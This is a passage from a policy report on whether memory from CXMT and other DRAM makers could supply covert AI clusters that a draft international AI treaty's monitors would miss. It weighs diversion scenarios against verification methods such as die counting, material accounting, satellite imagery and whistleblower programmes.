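CXMT is the most likely manufacturer. Epoch AI points out that Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version with the same bandwidth. Four eight-layer stacks would give exactly that, and CXMT can make eight-layer stacks. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom, non-standard HBM, which would let them close some of the bandwidth gap. They think Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it.

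It is not clear how much of this memory exists yet. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM, which would need nearly a million stacks in 2026. That looks high, because Downing reported in late November that there was no volume production. But the large covert cluster would need a sixth of that many stacks, and the smaller one less than a five-hundredth.

### Would commodity memory still matter?

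In the next year or two, commodity memory mainly helps a state that wants a large covert cluster without hurting its own AI companies. Any Chinese HBM put in a secret data centre is HBM that Huawei or Cambricon cannot sell to waiting customers. Diverting a few days of CXMT's LPDDR5X output would be much less disruptive.

That advantage will fade if CXMT's HBM lines grow as Wang and colleagues forecast and their yields improve. A state could then take the HBM it needed from those lines and get faster accelerators with fewer logic dies. Commodity memory would be useful mostly for running trained models cheaply.

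CXMT's HBM is a worse problem for monitors than its DDR5 and LPDDR5X. Inspectors would be there to count HBM, and if they were posted only at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, they would miss all of CXMT's.

However, a treaty could fix this problem. If China signed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, CXMT's HBM lines would fall under the same rule as SK Hynix's. HBM needs its own etching, stacking and testing steps, so inspectors with access could count the stacks. The main risk would be a second set of stacking lines that China had not declared.

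Commodity memory would matter more under such a treaty because inspectors would not track it. A state that cheated by using it would have to accept slower accelerators and would need extra logic dies from SMIC or Huawei, where the treaty would presumably also place inspectors.

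## What would monitoring of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron miss?

Inspectors who worked only at the three major suppliers would miss about an eighth of the world's DRAM, most of it from CXMT. How serious that gap is depends mainly on whether China joins the agreement. Inspectors would see none of CXMT's output if China stayed outside, but would at least have access to its HBM lines if China joined. Even then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does not clearly require anyone to track DDR5 or LPDDR5X, whether CXMT or Samsung makes it.

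### How much of the market the three suppliers cover

The table shows DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026. CXMT's figure comes from its own accounts. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives TrendForce's figures for the other named companies. The last row is the remainder of TrendForce's total of $192.6 billion.

| Company | Home | DRAM revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | $72.8 billion | 37.8% |
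| SK Hynix | South Korea | $55.3 billion | 28.7% |
| Micron | United States | $39.8 billion | 20.6% |
| CXMT | China | $17.8 billion | 9.2% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | $4.2 billion | 2.2% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | $1.5 billion | 0.8% |
| PSMC | Taiwan | $0.2 billion | 0.1% |
| All others | | About $1 billion | 0.5% |

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together have 87.1% of revenue and a similar share of bits. At Counterpoint's average price, reported by 박, the quarter's sales come to about 13 exabytes, of which CXMT sold between 9% and 10%. Counterpoint Research (2026) also puts CXMT at about 9% of the world's bits. If the smaller makers' share of bits is close to their share of revenue, the three major suppliers produce about 87% of bits.

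Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron's combined share of DRAM revenue fell from 94% in the second quarter of 2025 to 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), while they kept practically all HBM revenue. The decline may slow because these companies are expanding too. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026) describes a plan to raise SK Hynix's capacity from 550,000 wafers a month to about a million by 2030. Counterpoint expects CXMT to have only about 11% of the world's DRAM bits in 2028.

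Monitors could learn from the three suppliers' records how many wafers each factory started, how many dies passed testing, and who bought the finished memory. HBM has so few customers that monitors could match almost every stack to a chip designer. Long-term contracts with price ceilings cover about half of commodity memory purchases, so monitors could see years ahead who had booked that supply. The rest is sold through shorter contracts and distributors, and the buyer on the invoice is often a company that puts the chips on modules and resells them.

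Monitoring 87% of the market could still miss a violator, who needs very little memory. CXMT's output in one quarter would equip about 30 clusters of 100,000 accelerators, including their servers. Even if monitors covered 99% of the market, the remaining 1% would be enough for a few such clusters each quarter.

### The draft treaty's article on chip production

Article VI of the draft would have monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues say this monitoring would cover the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, then testing, packaging and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not track its output. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and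 then leave the treaty.

The article has different rules for sales inside and outside the group of member states:

| Goods | Sales within or between member states | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Need the consent of the whole Executive Council | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

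DDR5 and LPDDR5X probably belong in the last row. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. Memory and logic companies name their processes differently, but the smallest features on CXMT's current dies are around half that size. Samsung would therefore need authorisation to sell DDR5 to a country outside the treaty. Inside a member state, CXMT could deliver any amount to a local data centre without telling anyone, even though a monitor looking for covert clusters would most want to know about those deliveries.

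### What it leaves unsettled about ordinary memory

The draft would monitor factories that make, or could make, AI chips and "relevant hardware", a phrase that negotiators would have to define in an annex. A broad annex could include LPDDR5X, since Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm now sell accelerators that use LPDDR or similar memory.

The explanatory notes suggest a narrower reading. Their list of where monitoring should start includes HBM, logic dies and inputs such as EUV lithography machines, but not ordinary DRAM. The same list appears in a version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would cause human extinction. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from accelerator companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, but they do not name any memory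 company.

Equipment for CXMT is hard to classify because the company uses many of the same machines for HBM and DDR5. If a new immersion scanner counted as equipment for making AI chips, the United States could veto the sale even after China joined the treaty, but the treaty would not restrict ordinary chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues want the stricter rule for equipment because an accelerator is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. China would probably resist a classification that let the United States veto equipment sales to its largest memory maker, which Counterpoint Research says plans to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035.

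An accelerator that used LPDDR5X instead of HBM would still be an AI chip under the treaty, and monitors would follow its logic die through packaging and into a server. They could not recognise it by a large HBM capacity, one of the clues suggested in the notes, but it would still have specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A state that wanted to use unrecorded memory would therefore also need unrecorded processors.

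### If China stayed outside

Suppose the United States, South Korea and their allies signed a monitoring agreement and China did not. CXMT would process wafers in Hefei, a neighbouring company would package the dies, and a module maker might then put them into server memory. One module maker, Powev, has begun mass-producing 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules with Chinese chips, according to Liu (2026). A Chinese data centre could buy those modules without any of these steps appearing in records available to the agreement's monitors.

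This is the only case in which CXMT would be wholly invisible to inspectors. Outsiders would still know roughly how much memory it made from its published quarterly accounts and its foreign equipment suppliers' sales records, but neither source shows where the memory went.

China would have made no promise, though, so it could openly train models of any size, using HBM if it had enough. Inspectors would have no more access to Huawei's accelerators and SMIC's logic dies than to CXMT's memory, so missing CXMT's DDR5 would be a small part of the problem. Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

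The agreement's members would have some leverage, because they could refuse to authorise DRAM sales to China by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Chinese phone, PC and server makers would then compete for CXMT's output, and every wafer used for an AI cluster would leave less memory for them. But a cluster needs so little of that output that refusing sales would mostly hurt ordinary manufacturers.

### If China joined and opened CXMT's factories

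China would have to let monitors into CXMT's HBM lines. But if the annex covered only HBM, more than 90% of CXMT's wafers would remain untracked, even with inspectors on the same site.

A treaty that tracked only HBM would leave commodity memory such as DDR5 untracked, whether it came from Samsung, Micron or CXMT. Once China is a member, the main gap is therefore commodity memory from every supplier.

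Negotiators could close part of this gap by requiring all DRAM makers to report production and sales. Monitors would then know how much memory CXMT made and who bought it first. The first buyer would often be a company like Powev, which sells to business customers, distributors and server brands, so the record could end one or two steps before the data centre. How far inspectors could follow the memory from there depends on their methods and access.

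### If China joined and cheated

The easiest way to cheat would be to divert memory from a declared factory. CXMT could report its production accurately but give a false destination for a few percent of it. Or a front company could buy server modules for an ordinary cloud business and send some to a covert cluster. If the treaty did not track commodity memory, China would have to hide only the accelerators and the cluster, not the memory sale.

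China could also keep a factory undeclared. A plant that processed 10,000 wafers a month, a thirtieth of CXMT's current capacity, could make all the memory for 100,000 accelerators and their servers in about three months. But a DRAM factory is expensive, takes years to build and needs scanners that foreign companies would have on record. If China could get the same memory by diverting a few days of CXMT's output, a secret factory would be worth building only when inspectors at declared factories can account for nearly every die.

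Production inside a factory declared for something else may be more plausible. YMTC plans to use about half of its new flash factory in Wuhan for DRAM and has already sent out samples of LPDDR, according to the blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (Borecraft, 2026). The post gives the factory's full capacity as 100,000 wafers a month. If YMTC could make DRAM as dense as CXMT's, half of that capacity could supply the large cluster in under three weeks. Inspectors who thought of YMTC as a flash company might not ask to see the DRAM lines.

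The treaty's procedure could make suspicions hard to investigate. Under Article III, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that one member suspects, and its decisions to act need consensus. On a plain reading, China could block an inspection of a factory on its own territory.

### Would higher imports give China away?

If a hidden cluster took memory that CXMT would otherwise have sold to phone and PC makers, those companies would need another supplier. Monitors at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron might then notice that sales to China had risen.

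The change would almost certainly be too small to detect. Memory for the large cluster and its servers is about 44 million gigabytes, or 0.3% of the DRAM the world buys in a quarter. World shipments grew by about 4% in the third quarter of 2026. To match that growth, CXMT would have to divert the memory for more than a million accelerators within three months.

Ordinary changes in CXMT's business would also hide the effect. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), CXMT's server revenue has passed its mobile revenue for the first time. Chinese phone makers may therefore need more imported memory simply because CXMT prefers to sell to data centres, but they may be unable to buy it during a shortage. TrendForce notes that high costs are pushing buyers towards modules with less capacity, so a diversion might slightly reduce the memory in each device without increasing imports.

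Monitors would need a complete record of commodity sales to look for this pattern. The draft would give them one for sales to countries outside the treaty, but would not require one for sales to China if China joined.

### SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi

SK Hynix makes a large part of its DRAM in China. Its Wuxi factory processes around 200,000 of the company's 550,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) puts the figure at 180,000 to 190,000 and says that about 90% of the factory's production uses the 1a process, one generation ahead of CXMT's G4.

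Wuxi processes fewer wafers than CXMT, but its denser dies make up for most of the difference. CXMT's claims imply about 1,460 dies of 16 gigabits per wafer for its G5 process, which is comparable to 1a. If a 1a wafer holds the same number and yields are equal, Wuxi would produce over nine tenths as much memory as CXMT at 185,000 wafers a month. If China stayed outside an agreement and kept inspectors out of Wuxi, the share of the world's DRAM production that inspectors could monitor would fall from about 87% to 78%.

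SK Hynix could still use its records to tell the South Korean government how many wafers its Wuxi factory had processed and where it had sent the memory. The Chinese state could not easily take much of that memory without the company noticing, so Wuxi would be a poor source for a secret programme. The factory would be more useful to China after an open break, when China could seize it along with any finished stock. China would then have the same problem as CXMT in getting parts and service from abroad.

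Wuxi's equipment should also be easier to track than CXMT's. In 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the blanket permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American machines into their Chinese factories. *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* (권, 2026) reports that Commerce now allows equipment that keeps existing factories running but in principle refuses licences for expansion or upgrades. Commerce has also limited how much equipment SK Hynix's flash factory in Dalian may import in 2026. If officials treat Wuxi the same way, its licences will show which American machines it receives.

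Monitors could see less if SK Hynix sold its Chinese plants. TrendForce's *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company is considering selling a stake in its Chongqing packaging plant, with Chinese funds and chip companies among the possible buyers. SK Hynix says it has not decided. TrendForce does not think the company is leaving China, and expects 30% to 35% of SK Hynix's DRAM capacity to be there in 2026.

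### CXMT's memory in other countries

CXMT's newest accounts don't show how much it sells abroad, because they include Hong Kong in revenue from outside mainland China and give no separate figure for it. That revenue was 95.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 63.8% of the total, up from 36.9% a year earlier, according to Edaily. CXMT's prospectus put foreign sales at 3% of revenue, excluding Hong Kong. Companies use Hong Kong to trade chips and settle payments in dollars, and memory sold to a trader there may go straight back to a factory in Shenzhen.

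Even 3% of CXMT's present output would be about 0.15 exabytes a year, enough for three of the large clusters. A foreign government that wanted DDR5 without appearing in the records of the three major suppliers could buy modules with CXMT chips. These would work in many ordinary computers. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte now supports them on all its DDR5 motherboards. If China was outside the agreement, member countries could ban such imports, but customs officers would have to check who made the dies in a module, not just its brand.

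Most foreign buyers could use this memory only in the servers. Accelerator manufacturers solder LPDDR5X next to the processor, so a country would need its own accelerator industry or a cooperative supplier to build covert accelerators around CXMT's chips.

### Which other states could do the same?

Very few countries have their own DRAM maker. The seven companies named in the revenue table are from South Korea, the United States, China and Taiwan, and all other companies together have about 0.5% of the market. Japan has a large DRAM factory, but Micron owns it. Europe has had no major producer since Qimonda went bankrupt.

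The United States could cheat in the same way with memory from Micron. Micron's DRAM revenue is more than twice CXMT's, and American companies design most of the world's accelerators. Chinese inspectors who counted only Micron's HBM would miss its DDR5, just as American inspectors would miss CXMT's. South Korea is in a similar position, with two much larger suppliers and Samsung's own logic factories.

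Taiwan's memory makers are small, but large enough to supply the 100,000-accelerator cluster, whose memory is worth about 16% of Nanya's revenue in one quarter. Much of their recent growth came from DDR4 and the even older DDR3, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). DDR4 is roughly half as fast as DDR5, so it would suit a cluster's servers better than its accelerators.

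Taiwan's political status also complicates any inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, mainly because of TSMC. Inspectors would have a reason to visit Nanya only if the agreement also covered ordinary memory.

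States without a DRAM factory could buy the memory they needed. Memory for a training run at the draft treaty's limit, including the servers' DDR5, costs about $7 million, or 0.004% of the world's quarterly DRAM sales. A few distributors could supply it without any order looking unusual, but the buyer would still have to find several hundred accelerators that no monitor had counted.

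## Could inspectors or intelligence agencies detect memory diverted from CXMT?

Inspectors with full access to CXMT's factories could probably work out how much memory it made. Finding out where it all went would be much harder, and a covert cluster needs such a small share of the output that ordinary accounting would miss the loss. Intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding the cluster's accelerators, its building or someone willing to talk. If China stayed outside an agreement, inspectors would have no access to the factories, leaving only outside evidence.

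### At the factory gate

Nuclear inspectors have spent more than 50 years checking that civilian plants don't supply weapons programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts their methods to factories that make AI chips. To catch a factory that reports less than it makes, Baker suggests putting instruments on its machines, monitoring its exits continuously and checking what it buys. All three measures could also work at a DRAM factory, though Baker was not writing about memory.

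Instruments on CXMT's machines would count wafers. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, as in the earlier estimate, the company's lithography scanners make about 6 million exposures a month. Factories repeat some bad exposures, so the number of exposures gives only a rough number of wafers. It would be better to count wafers at the final electrical test, where machines check every die on a finished wafer. Inspectors would also have to protect the instruments from tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, data authentication and regular equipment tests.

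Exit monitoring comes from missile treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union used it at three missile assembly plants, sending 30 monitors to live and work nearby. The monitors checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

Memory is much smaller than a missile, so monitors would have to check even small containers. Factories usually move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 each, so CXMT fills about 400 carriers a day. At an 80% yield, one carrier of G4 wafers holds the main memory for about 300 accelerators. Four carriers would be enough for the accelerators in a training run at the draft treaty's ceiling. In Hefei, the monitored perimeter would also need to include the neighbouring packaging companies.

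Inspectors could also check CXMT's purchases, because the company has to buy a blank wafer for every wafer of memory it makes. CXMT spent 980 million yuan on silicon wafers in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Memory Chip Giant CXMT Gets Final Nod for Chinese Mainland’s Largest IPO*. If a blank wafer cost 400 yuan on average, CXMT bought 2.45 million of them, or 204,000 a month. That is plausible, since its capacity was about 265,000 a month at the end of the year. But if the average price was 10% lower, CXMT bought 270,000 more wafers over the year, enough for the accelerators in more than 30 large clusters. Inspectors would therefore need delivery counts from the suppliers, as well as a count of the wafers that CXMT uses only to test its machines.

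Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a cruder check, in which inspectors could estimate the most a factory could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This wouldn't show how much the factory actually produces. CXMT reportedly runs at 95% of capacity, and the remaining 5% is 15,000 wafers a month, nearly twice what the accelerators in the 100,000-accelerator cluster would take.

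Baker also considers production on undeclared machines or in undeclared factories. Inspectors would compare each building with its declared floor plan, look for extra machines and watch for new ones arriving. This would help at a site like YMTC's factory in Wuhan, where DRAM and flash lines will share a building. To find an undeclared factory, Baker would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections.

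All these measures test whether CXMT reports its production honestly. None of them would reveal a false destination if the order left through a monitored gate with a correct count.

### Balancing the books

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the declarations by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. For each plant and period, they can calculate how much material is missing from the books:

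unaccounted for = opening stock + declared input − declared output − closing stock

The difference is almost never exactly zero, even at a plant that diverts nothing, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than those errors could explain.

The same calculation for CXMT needs an extra step, because blank wafers go in and working dies come out. Inspectors would predict the number of working dies by multiplying the number of wafers by the dies on each wafer and by the yield. If CXMT started 300,000 wafers a month, all G4, and 0.25% of its annual output went missing, the loss would be 9,000 wafers' worth of dies, slightly more than 100,000 accelerators need for their main memory.

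- 3.6 million wafers × 970 dies per wafer = 3.49 billion dies
- 3.49 billion dies × 80% yield = 2.79 billion good dies
- 0.25% of 2.79 billion = 7 million missing dies
- 1 percentage point of yield = 35 million dies

An error of one percentage point in the estimated yield would therefore change the estimated output by five times the size of the diversion. If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 78% and 82%, a year's output without any diversion could be from 2.72 to 2.86 billion dies. Diverting 7 million dies would look the same as a yield of 79.8% instead of 80%.

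Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a diversion and will accept a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the diversion has to be at least about 3.3 times the standard error of their estimate. With a standard error of two percentage points of yield, the smallest diversion they could reliably detect would be 8.2% of annual output, which is almost a month of CXMT's production and enough for 3.6 million accelerators. To detect the 0.25% diversion, they would need a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points.

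CXMT's real yield changes by more than that in normal operation. In October 2026 the company said it was getting more chips from each wafer (곽, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*), and its president said yield gains had helped cut costs in the third quarter (Zhang). The product mix also matters. G5 is supposed to fit 50% more dies on a wafer, so if inspectors misjudged the share of wafers on G5 by half a percentage point, their prediction would be off by 0.25%.

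Sampling more wafers would remove only some of the uncertainty. Random differences between wafers average out over 3.6 million of them, but a consistent error does not. If inspectors relied on CXMT's own summaries for the yield, and those understated it slightly all year, every wafer would add to the discrepancy.

Balancing the books every month would make a sudden loss easier to detect, since 9,000 wafers is 3% of one month's production, but it could be expensive. A full stocktake at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors between 7 and 14 days, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites, and the plant tends to shut down for it. A week without sales would cost CXMT about 9 billion yuan at its third-quarter rate. Baker's cost estimates for AI inspections assume that inspectors can check a chip factory's output without interrupting production.

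### Counting dies one by one

Nuclear accounting is least precise for powders and liquids, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. Fuel assemblies are easier to account for because each one has a serial number. Memory dies are also separate items, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on an estimated yield if they could count them.

The machines that test wafers already record which dies pass. If inspectors received that record directly from the machines, they would know exactly how many dies were good, and 7 million missing ones would no longer be within the margin of error. The database would grow by about 2.8 billion entries a year, which is manageable. Inspectors would also need to watch the factory destroy its rejects, or count any that it sells as lower-grade memory.

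CXMT would probably object, because its yield is one of its most valuable secrets. It has published no yield figure for G5. Baker finds that worries about commercial secrets also shaped nuclear negotiations, and that states eventually accepted inspectors close to sensitive equipment. Inspectors might reduce the problem by having a sealed computer at the factory check the totals and report only discrepancies.

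Counting dies at the factory doesn't show where they end up, so monitors would also need identifiers that stay with the memory after sale. DDR5 modules already have a small chip that stores a serial number and the name of the company that made the dies, although a treaty would need an identifier that is harder to counterfeit. Monitors could then pick serial numbers at random from CXMT's delivery records and ask each buyer to show them the memory.

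Baker gives a formula for how many items inspectors have to check in a sample like this. If a share *s* of the items is missing and inspectors want a probability *p* of choosing at least one of them, then

checks needed = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *s*)

Inspectors would need to make 920 checks to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of 0.25%. The smaller training run, including its servers, takes about 310 wafers, or 0.009% of a year's output, so detecting that diversion would take about 27,000 checks. That is close to the number of seals the IAEA checked each year in 2019 and 2020, which was about 25,000.

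However, memory is harder to find than a sealed container of uranium at a known plant, because CXMT's chips go into phones that people carry around, lose and throw away. If 1% of the chips that monitors asked to see were missing for innocent reasons, 920 checks would turn up about nine of these gaps and two caused by diversion. Random checks would work much better for server memory in declared data centres, where the modules stay in one place for years.

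### Evidence from outside

Governments without inspectors in Hefei could still learn a good deal about CXMT's total output, but much less about its customers.

| Evidence | What it shows about total output | What it shows about destination |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and share filings | A rough figure, from revenue and prices | Some large customers |
| Satellite images | New factories and when they open | Almost nothing |
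| Electricity use | Possibly a large hidden production line | Nothing about buyers |
| Packaging firms' records | A close count, with the type of package | The next company in the chain |
| Insiders | Partial and hard to confirm | Possibly the final user |

CXMT's accounts supported the earlier estimate that it sold between 1.2 and 1.3 exabytes in the third quarter. That range is too imprecise to reveal a diversion, since it spans more than twice the memory that the large cluster and its servers need. Market researchers' figures aren't precise enough either. 박 reports Counterpoint's market shares in whole percentages, and one percent of the quarter's DRAM sales would equip about three large clusters.

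Analysts' estimates for factories differ by similar amounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT closes up 466 percent in Shanghai debut*, Citrini's model puts CXMT within 25,000 wafers a month of Micron at the end of 2026, which implies about 375,000 for Micron. Wang and colleagues expect 385,000. These estimates differ by 10,000 wafers a month, more than the whole diversion in the worked example, even though Micron is an American company that outsiders have studied for decades.

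The auditors concluded in *审计报告* (Audit Report) that CXMT's accounts were fair in all material respects. That standard allows for small errors, but a diversion might not cause even those, because CXMT would correctly record a sale if a front company paid the market price. Before the listing, the Shanghai exchange asked about CXMT's sales model, customers and revenue, as the company's December 2025 replies show. But such questions mainly help investors confirm that customers exist and pay, and a treaty monitor needs to know what customers did with the memory.

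Satellites would show CXMT's Shanghai factory going up, but not the conversion of an existing line from G4 to G5. Electricity use doesn't closely follow a memory factory's output, because much of the power goes into keeping the air clean and the temperature steady. A large discrepancy between electricity use and reported output would still be suspicious, and Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used China's energy consumption to question its reported growth. But diverting a wafer doesn't change how much electricity the factory uses to make it.

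Inspectors could compare CXMT's records with those of its packaging companies, which know how many dies they receive from CXMT, how many finished chips they send out and what kind of package they used. An unusual package, such as the custom part that CXMT may make for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, would suggest that the memory was going into accelerators. But one of them, Xinfeng, depends almost entirely on CXMT, so inspectors would need to examine Xinfeng's records and stock themselves.

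People who worked on a diversion would know the most about where the memory went. Wasil and colleagues propose rewarding those who report it, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An engineer in Hefei would take a much greater personal risk than they did, and might have no safe way to contact an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regularly interviewing employees in person.

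False paperwork can also expose a project. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite, which it told the IAEA was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building that inspectors suspected was a reactor. A false buyer for CXMT's memory would also need invoices, deliveries and a believable business that all matched. A treaty that required CXMT to declare more details would give inspectors more chances to find a contradiction.

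### Finding the cluster

Diverted memory is useful to a state only once it is running next to accelerators, so monitors could also look for the data centres that house them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that looking for secret data centres could be useful but probably wouldn't be enough to verify an agreement on its own. They would rather track chips from the factory. They think a search for buildings might be effective if an agreement only required finding sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

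They are pessimistic partly because a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so the same computing power would need only a quarter of the electricity three years later. And because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, monitors might have to find clusters of 5,000 chips as well as the largest data centres.

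The large cluster in the earlier calculations would exceed the 50,000-chip threshold if it used 100,000 slow accelerators, but not if it used 40,000 Ascend 950s. The smaller training run needs between 440 and 1,100 chips, far below the threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a test they cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed four smaller ones. They note that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, they don't think monitors could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

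The large cluster, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, would draw about 60 megawatts if built with Ascend 950s, so satellite images would probably show the building unless the state hid it. The smaller cluster would draw only about 0.7 megawatts with the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of roughly that size or larger.

Satellite images can show a building without revealing what it is used for. Analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, then combine the images with permits and other documents, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of AI hardware, and that even a well-studied site may have unknown users. These problems are surely greater in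 China than in the United States. If inspectors were looking for a 60-megawatt site, satellite images would mostly give them a list of places to visit.

Satellite images of a site may be most useful before it opens. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that they are most useful during construction and maintenance. Underwater data centers are unusual, but old images of a building under construction could also help inspectors examine sites on land.

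No single method looks sufficient, so researchers have drawn up longer and longer lists. Wasil and colleagues describe ten:

- **Without the suspected state's cooperation:** satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence
- **With its permission:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers
- **With changes to the hardware:** chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses

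Several of these methods would work poorly against a cluster built around CXMT's memory. Chinese logic dies and Chinese memory might never cross a border, so customs officers would have little to examine. The two hardware methods would have to use the accelerator's processor, because a DRAM die only stores data and cannot report its location.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the companies that supply data centres, since these buildings need many specialised parts besides chips. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including a group for detecting covert projects, and ranks the groups by a rough comparison of costs and benefits.

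Nuclear history offers some hope that intelligence agencies could detect diverted memory. Inspectors repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities under the older IAEA rules, but intelligence agencies told them where to look in Syria, North Korea and Iran. According to Baker, every such weapons programme was either discovered by other states or abandoned before it produced a bomb. However, those programmes took years, whereas the smaller training run would be over in six months. The United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile only about five years after the work began.

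Scher and colleagues suggest that an agreement could at first cover only larger clusters, then lower the size threshold as intelligence services improve. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But starting with larger clusters would give a state more time to hide its chips.

### Should monitors count memory at all?

Logic dies are better to count than memory dies, partly because there are fewer of them. The 40,000 Ascend 950s in the large cluster would need 80,000 main logic dies and about 2.6 million memory dies. On the lower estimate of China's advanced capacity, the logic dies would take 0.8% of a year's wafers. Comparing expected output with recorded output would still miss a share that small, because the estimated yield for these large logic dies is 35%, and an error of one percentage point would change expected output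 by almost 3%.

An accelerator's logic die is easier to monitor than commodity memory because, like HBM, it has almost no use outside accelerators. A treaty can require the manufacturer to register every die, and any unregistered die is then evidence of cheating. An unregistered LPDDR5X chip isn't, because LPDDR5X is also used in phones and laptops.

Scher and Thiergart make a related argument against monitoring data centres. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and they thought monitors should watch no more than they needed to. Tracking all commodity memory would be far more intrusive, and monitors would spend much of their time on innocent discrepancies. Baker's comparison with nuclear costs also depends on commodity chips not providing a loophole.

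The best argument for watching memory is that the count of logic dies could be wrong. Huawei may have factories that monitors don't know about, and a state could already have logic dies in storage when it enters an agreement, just as Huawei once had 2.9 million from TSMC. Those dies would not appear in new production records. If the state had not also stockpiled memory, it would have to get some, and an unexplained order could be the first sign of a hidden cluster.

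Memory can also limit how many accelerators a country makes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. This is a reason to count HBM closely, including CXMT's. It is a weaker reason to count DDR5 and LPDDR5X, because CXMT already makes much more of them than any plausible cluster would need.

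A treaty could use purchases of commodity memory to check declared accelerator production without tracking every chip. Companies that assemble accelerators would declare how much memory they bought and how many accelerators they finished. A company that bought enough LPDDR5X for 50,000 accelerators and declared 40,000 would have to show inspectors the remaining memory. CXMT and other DRAM makers would keep several years of delivery records, which inspectors could open when a satellite image or a whistleblower gave them a reason. Inspectors couldn't find a hidden cluster through these rules alone, but they could trace the memory in a suspicious building back to the company that bought it.
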